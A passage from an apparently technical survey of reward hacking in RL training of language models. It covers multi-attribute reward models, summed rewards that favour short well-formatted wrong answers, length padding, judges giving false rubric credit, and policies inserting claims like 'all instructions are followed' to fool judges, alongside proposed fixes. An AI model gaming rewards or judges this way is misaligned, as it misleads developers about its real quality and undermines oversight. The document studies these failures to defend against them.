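| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Because the budget applies to the squares of the attributes, raising an attribute uses more of the budget the higher it already is. At first the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement, and the true total rises. Past 5, the losses outweigh the gains. The last step in the table raises the listed total by 0.14 and lowers the true total by 1.86.

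Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles at one state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. In this example the lowest value is zero, which limits the damage. Their main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. True utility then ends below any chosen level, whichever attributes are listed. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the possible states at or above it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable.

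Length is also a limited resource in a language model's answer. A warning about uncertainty takes up words that could add detail, so if the reward measures detail but not candour, the policy can score higher by dropping the warning. However, the theorem assumes a real trade-off and optimization carried to its limit. Some qualities improve together, and developers usually stop training before that limit.

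A reward model can also penalize a behavior that none of its dimensions names. ArmoRM has no score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, yet *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a library for examining the internals of reward models, found that ArmoRM strongly penalizes it. At least one of ArmoRM's 19 scores evidently covers sycophancy under another name.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the list during optimization. At each revision, the designers list the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", meaning the utility gained per unit of resource. In the example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the original list is right. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop or change the list. Revising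 the list guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes slowly compared with the revisions. ArmoRM's weights vary from prompt to prompt, but they don't change with what the policy has already gained or lost.

### A score that drifts from its name

Even a complete list of dimensions does not help if a score measures something other than the quality it is named for. Most of ArmoRM's scores rise with length, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from them, using an existing dataset to choose the multiple.

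Suppose that in such a dataset every extra 100 words raises the helpfulness score by 0.02 and the verbosity score by 0.05. Subtracting 0.4 times the verbosity score from the helpfulness score then cancels the effect of length exactly. Suppose the policy then finds a kind of padding, such as restating the question, that raises helpfulness by 0.02 per 100 words but verbosity by only 0.02. The corrected score rises by 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.012 for every 100 words of padding.

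Even an effect that small can matter under GRPO. If four equally good answers contain 100, 200, 300 and 400 words of this padding, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The score would still be labeled "helpfulness", and its average would rise during training as if the answers were becoming more helpful.

Length is the best-known source of drift, but not the only one. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate scores for quality and length. When they used it to train a policy on prompts unlike the reward model's training data, the policy's score from their gold reward model fell. They conclude that correcting for length alone isn't enough. According to *reward-lens*, ArmoRM also rewards a confident tone and formatting, while Skywork, a single-number reward model,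 penalizes both. Since ArmoRM's total is a weighted sum of its named scores, these preferences must enter through at least one of those scores.

### Format and length rise while accuracy falls

A policy can exploit the sum even when every score measures what its name promises. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics problems with three rewards, each between 0 and 1 and computed by a rule:

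- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the known one.
- Format is 1 if the response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block.
- Length is 1 up to 2,800 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

With equal weights, the profiles [1,0,0] and [0,1,0] both score 1, although the first answer is correct and the second is only well formatted. Yuan and colleagues call this "profile aliasing". GRPO receives only the sum, so it reinforces both answers equally.

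With Qwen3-4B, the average summed reward rose abruptly between steps 35 and 40, from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The policy had started to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which score [0,1,1] on accuracy, format and length.

The rules make short wrong answers attractive on hard problems. Suppose a long attempt scores 3 if it finishes in time with the right answer and 0 if it hits the limit before closing its answer block, while a short wrong answer in the right format scores 2. The long attempt then scores higher on average only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

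The table shows Qwen3-4B's average scores on three math benchmarks (MATH-500, AMC and AIME) after training with different weights. DRBO-delta is an earlier method that gives more weight to whichever score has improved most recently.

| Weights in training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
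| DRBO-delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Adaptive (Yuan and colleagues) | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with equal weights greatly improved the mean but reduced the model's accuracy by a third. On AIME, the hardest set, accuracy fell from 26.04 to 6.77.

The equal-weight policy fell short even by the reward its developers chose, which put two thirds of the weight on format and length. DRBO-delta produced a policy that scored higher on correctness, format and length. The equal-weight policy got stuck because, once nearly every answer in a group has the profile [0,1,1] (incorrect, but with acceptable format and length), GRPO has few correct answers left to reinforce.

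Adding up scores doesn't always lower accuracy. Under equal weights, DeepSeek-Math-7B improved from 8.49 to 15.87. The training algorithm also mattered a good deal. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the same equal weights but used PPO, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, accuracy was 54.34, close to where it started. These are mostly single runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

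They found a similar problem when the two rewards were correctness and citation quality, both scored by automatic evaluators. Llama 3.1 8B trained on ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, with equal weights on the two rewards. Its citation score rose from 38.87 to 71.71, but its correctness fell from 21.67 to 14.83. In one answer that shows the same shortcut, a model cited a passage containing the requested name, Rob Davies, but described a government department and never gave the name.

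### Weights that favour the lagging score

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to recalculate the weights as training proceeds. For each score i, they keep running estimates of its average μ, its standard deviation σ and its latest change Δ, and compute three factors:

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big) \qquad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon} \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

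Softplus is the function log(1 + eˣ), which is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large x. S is large when a score is below the average of all the scores, V is large when the score varies a lot relative to its own average, and P is large when the score is stagnant or falling. Each score's weight is proportional to the product of S, V and P, scaled so that the weights average 1.

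Suppose accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, every individual score is 0 or 1, and the scores haven't changed recently. With the settings from the mathematics experiment (k_s = 5, λ = 1), the weight is about 2.60 for accuracy and 0.20 for each of the others. A short wrong answer in the right format now gets a reward of 0.40 instead of 2. In the hard-problem example, a long attempt has a higher expected reward than a short one if it succeeds more than about 13% of the time, down from 67%.

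This raised accuracy to 60.72, above the untrained model, but format and length scores were 24 to 25 points lower than with equal weights. On AIME, only 42.71% of answers had the required format. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer reasoning, which more often hits the 3,000-token limit and loses both rewards. DeepSeek-Math-7B lost almost nothing, with format at 97.19 compared with 97.80. The citation task showed no such tradeoff. On ELI5, Llama scored 65.33 for correctness and 76.98 for citations, both higher than with equal weights.

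A developer who wants more accuracy could give it a larger fixed weight. Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and accuracy reached only 45.92. When they started from the same weights but let them adapt, accuracy reached 57.39.

The method relies on every score being valid. It gives more weight to scores that are low and erratic. This is sensible when the scores come from a rule that checks answers, but a badly trained attribute scorer might also produce low, erratic scores. Adaptive weights would then push the policy towards the least trustworthy score. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting doesn't check the rewards themselves.

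### Stopping a score before it misleads

An older approach limits how far training pushes each score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small model, to continue everyday conversations in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the words matched a reference reply. The other used a trained classifier to measure whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for human judgment.

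Training on either reward alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. The reward value at which quality starts to fall is called the "proxy point". A surface fitted to quality as a function of both rewards peaked at different values from the two separate proxy points, so a developer can't safely find the limit for each named score in isolation.

They then trained the policy to stay close to its starting point while bringing each reward to its limit. In symbols, the objective is

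$$v_0 + \sum_i \mu_i (v_i - \theta_i)$$

where v_0 is the reward for staying close, v_i is the expected value of reward i, θ_i is its limit, and μ_i is a weight that training adjusts. The weight grows while a reward is below its limit and shrinks once it is above. In the most successful version it can become negative and push the reward back down. Yuan and colleagues' weights can't do that, because they are always positive.

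Two constrained versions gave better quality than ordinary training with fixed weights, and the best one was also more stable when training ran three times as long. Limits set 10% too high or too low gave worse results. But finding the limits requires a measure of true quality, which developers lack. The theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a method designed to extend that guarantee to the last policy.

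Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, need less information. They assume only that the developer knows the correlation r between the reward and true quality on the starting policy's answers. Many different true rewards are consistent with that correlation, and they train the policy to do well under the worst of them. Their guarantee, written here in units of quality, is

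$$\text{change in quality} \ge V\left(r z - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - z^2}\right)$$

V is the standard deviation of true quality among the starting policy's answers. The new policy's average reward is z standard deviations above the starting policy's, and χ² measures how far its answers have moved from the starting policy's answers.

Gans's three-answer example, where the correlation was 0.88, is a good test of the formula. For the early stage, when the policy mostly gave the best answer, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.12. For the final stage, when the policy gave only the worst answer, it allows a loss of up to 0.34. Both figures equal the actual changes, because with only three answers very few true rewards fit the correlation. With many possible answers, the guaranteed figure would fall below the actual change.

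A version for named features assumes true quality is some weighted sum of them and finds the worst plausible weights. A developer can read those weights to see which feature the policy relies on too much. This helps with badly chosen weights, but it can't reveal a quality that is missing from the features.

### Thirteen questions and a learned sum

Early evidence that named qualities resist exploitation comes from Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They prompted a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including factuality, readability and whether it was too long. They added the answer's length as a 14th feature and fitted the features' weights to human preferences.

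To test for exploitation, they followed Gao and colleagues' best-of-n method and checked whether the gold score rose with each scorer's own score as n increased. The table shows the rank correlation between the two scores, where 1 means they always rose together. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an assistant, and SHP contains replies to online posts.

| Scorer | Largest n | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
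| Named features, rated by GPT-3.5 | 16 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Named features, rated by Flan-T5 | 256 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard single-number model | 256 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

GPT-3.5 was tested under much lighter selection, so Flan-T5 is the fairer comparison with the standard model. Both have 3 billion parameters and used the same preference data, but Flan-T5 stayed much closer to the gold model.

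The named features may explain only part of the improvement. In a separate test, Claude 2 compared each scorer's picks with random answers. It preferred the standard model's picks 58.8% of the time and the full feature set's picks 74.2% of the time, but a single prompted question about helpfulness was enough to reach 70.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking a general-purpose model, and the difference between one question and the full set is within the margin of error. Best-of-n selection is also a mild test. The answers came from a 780-million-parameter model that was not trained against the scorer, so no policy could learn what the scorer overrates.

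A feature's name alone is a poor guide to its weight in the fitted model. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, helpfulness had the largest weight, 0.246, but when Flan-T5 answered the same questions about the same data, its weight was 0.037. Regressions often give opposing weights to overlapping features. With Flan-T5, "easy to understand" had a weight of 0.124 and "readability" had −0.120, so a policy that made its answers clearer could gain on one and lose nearly as much on the other. A developer who can see every weight may therefore still not know whether the model will teach a policy to write clearly.

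### Training on learned attributes

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people rated on qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They built the policy and reward models on Gemma 2B and took the prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score.

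Zhang and colleagues first trained an attribute model and a single-number model separately and averaged their outputs. During reinforcement learning, the gold score rose steadily along with the training reward, and the combination did better than the earlier methods ODIN and GRM. In best-of-n selection, however, it did worse than the single-number model alone. They blame the attribute model, which had less training data and made the combination worse.

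They then trained a single-number score and the attribute scores on top of one shared network, and this version clearly outperformed the others in both tests. It did about equally well when the reward used only the single-number score. Learning to predict the attribute ratings had improved the shared network, so the reward did not need to include the attribute scores. The more robust reward can therefore be a single number, which doesn't show why a response scored as it did.

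A plain average of attribute scores doesn't force a policy to balance them, because a gain of 0.2 on one attribute makes up for a loss of 0.2 on another, as the mathematics runs showed. Zhang and colleagues expected training on attribute ratings to help because the policy would have to balance the attributes and couldn't raise the total through helpfulness alone. Their results support the training method more than they support this explanation.

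Yuan and colleagues trained policies against three of ArmoRM's scores: helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The average of the three rose from 57.91 to 78.92 for Qwen3-4B under equal weights and from 77.75 to 81.01 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adaptive weights added about half a point. But the policies were trained on these same scores, so either real improvement or exploitation could have produced the rise.

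The three scores also rose together, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the high correlation between them. No score lagged behind the others, so the adaptive weights had little to correct. If padding or a confident tone raised all three at once, the scores would look balanced.

One way to check is to leave some attributes out of training and see what happens to them. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained on pairs of ArmoRM's attributes and evaluated on five, three of them unseen in training. This design can expose a trade-off between listed and unlisted qualities. It is less able to detect drift, because all of ArmoRM's scores come from the same internal state, so a feature that distorts one score may distort the others.

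### Can odd or flawed answers fool an attribute score?

Researchers have tested single-number reward models more thoroughly than attribute scores. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one with a specific flaw. For 784 of the pairs, two lawyers prepared questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping the length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers were on average only 1% longer, so length can't explain a preference for them. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

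Eight single-number reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model fell below 70% on at least one kind of flaw, and which flaws these were varied by model. When the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats, GRM, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored the good answer higher only 21.4% of the time, so it evidently gave unqualified advice higher scores.

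The results for FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, are the most relevant to ArmoRM:

| Flaw | Good answer preferred | After editing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or unsupported authority | 81.3% | 80.8% |
| Missing or inverted reasoning | 78.6% | 94.3% |
| Excessive agreement or missing caveats | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| Answer to a different question | 53.5% | 62.4% |
| Polished style that hides errors | 75.7% | 76.7% |

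The editing method, HARVE, changes the weights these models use to compute a score. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and the score is a weighted sum of them, w · h. For each chosen flaw, HARVE takes pairs of answers that fooled the model and averages the difference between h for the flawed answer and h for the good one. This average is the direction in which the flaw moves h. HARVE then removes the part of w that lies along those directions. Across the eight models, this raised the preference for good answers on the chosen flaws by an average of 21.1 percentage points, without retraining.

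Each of ArmoRM's 19 scores has the same form, with its own weights w_i applied to a shared h. Wang and colleagues also took that h from an existing single-number reward model built on Llama 3 8B and left it unchanged while they fitted the 19 sets of weights. The gap between a flawed and a good answer on attribute i is therefore

$$w_i \cdot (h_{\text{flawed}} - h_{\text{good}})$$

The basic weakness carries over because, if the network gives the two answers nearly the same h, all 19 scores will be nearly the same for both, whatever the scores are named.

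The error rates don't carry over, because every attribute has different weights. A missing caveat might raise "helpfulness", lower "honesty" and leave "coherence" unchanged. *reward-lens* offers some support for this, since ArmoRM used different internal components for different qualities, while Skywork used mostly the same ones for all of them. HARVE's edit could in principle also work on one attribute at a time, but its experiments cover only models that output a single number.

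RewardHackBench contains plausible answers with hidden faults, so it doesn't test how an attribute score would treat a blank space or a lone colon. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested a single-number reward model and found that it gave high scores to most of their meaningless strings. A linear score has no protection against such inputs, because it assigns a number to any h, including one far from its training data. Summing many weighted attributes reduces the effect of an error in one of them. If a string raises "honesty" by 0.2 and that score has a weight of 0.05, the total rises by only 0.01, although GRPO can still amplify that difference.

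## What happens when a judge model marks the named criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues used the same training runs to measure both weaknesses of a rubric reward, misreading by the judge and gaps in the list of criteria. Their results therefore show how much a better judge helps with each.

For each answer, the judge reports g_k = 1 if criterion k holds and 0 if it doesn't. With w_k as the criterion's weight, the reward is

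$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Every weight in these datasets was positive, so the second sum, which covers things to avoid, was zero. The reward was therefore the share of the rubric's total weight that the judge credited.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions from RubricHub, a dataset with rubrics generated by language models. For each subject, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, which the refusing policy in Liu and colleagues' study had fooled. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference. The judges' errors arose naturally, whereas Wang and colleagues planted biases in their judges.

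Before training, they compared each judge's verdicts on the untrained policy's answers with the panel's majority vote:

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | False credits, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

The false-credit rate is a share of all verdicts, so it understates how often a given credit is false. The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria by weight, so false credits, at 10.3% of all verdicts, made up a large part of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave.

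### How much of the new credit is false

During training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts every 25 steps. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited at one test but had not credited at the test before, and asked how many the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

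If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. A criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel model accepts it, so the measure tends to undercount exploitation.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

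With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement by the end of training was false credit. Using larger policies did not reduce it. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate is a share, so it can also rise because there is less real improvement left to make. The panel's scores suggest that this partly explains the rise. In the weak medical run, the policy's panel score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then drifted down to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed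 close to it.

The strong judge's 15% to 28% is harder to interpret, because some of the credits that count as exploited may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject, and the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did. It scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails, while the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored clearly lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

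### Three kinds of false credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and described each mistake in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into types.

The examples below use criteria that *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints from a RubricHub question about nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. The answers are invented.

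| Type | Share | What the criterion requires | An answer the judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compound | 36.0% | Less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7 | "It is less common after age 5." |
| Implicit as explicit | 34.6% | Cases decline after about age 5 as ligaments and bones develop | "It affects toddlers because their ligaments are loose." |
| Imprecise verification | 29.4% | The peak is between 2 and 3 years | "It is most common in early childhood." |

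In the first example, the judge accepts an answer that meets only half of a two-part requirement. In the second, it fills in a claim missing from the answer, and in the third, it accepts the right topic in place of the right fact. The judge that accepted 80 °C as the boiling point in the mountains made the third kind of mistake.

The proportions barely changed with the subject, the stage of training or the judge, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b. As training went on, the policy was apparently producing more answers that nearly met a criterion, rather than discovering new tricks. The judges kept marking these answers as if they fully met it.

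Clearer instructions to the judge may not help much. The grading prompt already instructed both judges to credit a criterion only if every part of it was met, but the most common mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was still crediting a compound criterion when only part of it was met. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would prevent this mistake but not the other two types.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

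Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge at all, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they work out how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\,\big]$$

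Here o is an answer the policy writes with the rubric in view, and ℓ is its average log-probability per token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or −0.22. A value near zero means that the policy would write much the same answer without seeing the rubric, which is the goal of the training.

The comparison works because the panel scores the policy's answers much higher when the policy can see the rubric. Before training, the model scored 0.75 on the medical questions with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. Training never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training, so they are a fairly stable reference for the measure.

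Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that climb for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak in every run, including the weak-judge runs, where the training reward kept rising and gave no signal to stop. Longer answers don't explain the result, since answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stalled.

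A developer could use this measure to stop a run when false credit takes over. It can't detect faults in the rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap was still closing at the end of training, and by then the policy had got worse in ways the rubric hardly covered.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's. The same three panel models did the grading both times. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost:

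| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger judge roughly halved the damage in medicine. When GPT-5.4 alone did the rating, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science the fall shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31, but the original model still won more often.

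Graders without a rubric still had criteria, because their instructions told them to rate conciseness, to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to put a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. These instructions count heavily against the kind of answer the rubric had encouraged, so the size of the reversal depends partly on them. The reversal was smaller on HealthBench questions, where graders without the rubric preferred the original on 57% of the 718 prompts for which both sets of graders reached a majority verdict.

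The choice of grader matters too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeats the comparison with other models. In medicine, two graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90%. The medical result therefore looks fairly solid, and the science result much less so.

### Criteria that ask for more

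Mahmoud and colleagues think the policy got worse because the rubrics mostly reward including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and more than half of that was for stating a specific fact. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

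By the final checkpoint with the strong judge, the policy met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, a criterion that a policy can satisfy with a stock sentence. Its score on the criteria against faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis of incomplete objectives, improving the listed qualities made others worse.

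The researchers also tracked the policy's answers to each prompt across eight checkpoints. When the policy met more presence criteria, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of its claims that were false had almost no correlation with the presence score (−0.01). This suggests that the policy makes more false claims mainly because it makes more claims overall.

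These results don't establish the cause, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the balance of criteria. Length, claims and presence scores could all have grown during training for some other reason. Testing this would require training otherwise identical policies on rubrics with more penalties or different weights. They also had only one run for each combination of subject and judge.

### The same criteria, added up differently

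*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* runs a controlled test of a different possible cause. It keeps the wording of the criteria and changes how they combine into a reward. When the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can miss the most important decision and make up the points on easier, less important criteria. Asked about a baby with a fever, a policy trained on a weighted sum wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

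The table gives scores for Qwen3-4B on HealthBench. Coverage uses the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness measures whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, using separate physician criteria held out from training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and the trained policies' scores are averages over three runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
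| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of it, so summing them causes part of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for much of the rest. In science, grouping the criteria as originally worded recovered much less.

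The incentive exists even before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, so a policy could do both and still increase its reward.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, also found that it helps to reward only answers that meet every criterion. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Its average benchmark score was 58.1 with a reward of 1 only for meeting every criterion, and 53.6 with a reward equal to the share of criteria met. Their benchmark also counts only answers that meet every criterion, which gave the strict reward an advantage.

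### Criteria that penalize faults

Developers can add penalties to rubrics that lack them. He et al. found that their policy had begun adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which the judge counted as evidence that they were. They added two criteria to every rubric, asking whether the answer was free of odd artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and whether it was complete to the last sentence. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the artifacts returned when they removed the criteria. They based this on reading sample answers and gave no counts. They had also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728 and made it harder to exploit.

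A criterion like this works for a fault that someone has already noticed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses failure clauses to anticipate faults. Each clause cancels the credit for a group of criteria if the answer meets a certain condition, such as delaying urgent care. In the editing test, recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the score under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 5.8 points under the full method. In training, though, the clauses raised appropriateness only from 34.5 to 36.8, which is within the variation between runs.

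Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, penalize faults without naming them in advance. Their reward, called FORK, splits an answer into sentences and has a judge decide whether each one is factually correct and whether it is needed to meet the rubric. Precision is the share of sentences that pass both tests, and recall is the usual rubric score. With equal weight on each, the reward is

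$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an answer has a recall of 0.8 and only 5 of its 20 sentences pass. Its precision is 0.25 and its reward is 0.38. If the policy cuts 12 of the failing sentences without changing recall, precision rises to 0.625 and the reward to 0.70. Under an ordinary rubric reward, both versions would score 0.8.

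A policy trained on the ordinary reward won 10.6% of comparisons against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical questions, and one trained with FORK won 68.0%. On HealthBench the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. The FORK policy's answers were less than half as long, with about the same rubric recall. FORK also did better than adding two general criteria on necessity and correctness to each rubric, and better than giving existing penalties more weight.

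These are the largest improvements among the replies, but the test favours the method. GPT-5.4 chose the winners using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for grading without a rubric, which, much like FORK's reward, stress conciseness and correctness. Ryu and colleagues report that the policy was still preferred under other instructions.

FORK also has a weakness when the rubric is incomplete. It counts a sentence as needed only if the sentence helps to meet some criterion, so a true and useful warning that the rubric's writer forgot to include lowers the answer's precision. An ordinary rubric reward would ignore the warning.

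### Attacking the rubric before training

Another approach is to look for a rubric's gaps before a policy does. RubricArmor, which a different team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describe in *Rubric Armor*, has language models attack and repair each rubric in turn:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion and still be bad.
2. The rubric's judge scores the answer. If it earns full marks, a second model checks that the fault is real and serious.
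3. A repairer rewrites the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The judge scores the bad answer again, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived. The new rubric stands only if the answer now loses marks and the reviewer approves.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the attacker's answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital, so the answer received full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

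On nine sets of answer pairs, the better answer scored higher under the repaired rubrics 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out an actual bad answer. The improvement didn't come from adding many criteria, since on one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

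The team then trained three policies with GRPO, using rubrics for 2,000 user queries. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and benchmark measure. It raised the smallest policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the strongest competitor.

The experiments did not track exploitation during training, so they support the central claim only indirectly. GPT-4.1 graded the benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues' policy had won high marks from the same model with invented rules. The attacker is also a prompted model that writes a few bad answers per query, while a policy in training writes thousands and gets a reward for each one that works. *MetaRubric* (2026) instead starts from the policy's own errors and revises the criteria during training.

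### Leaving out criteria at random

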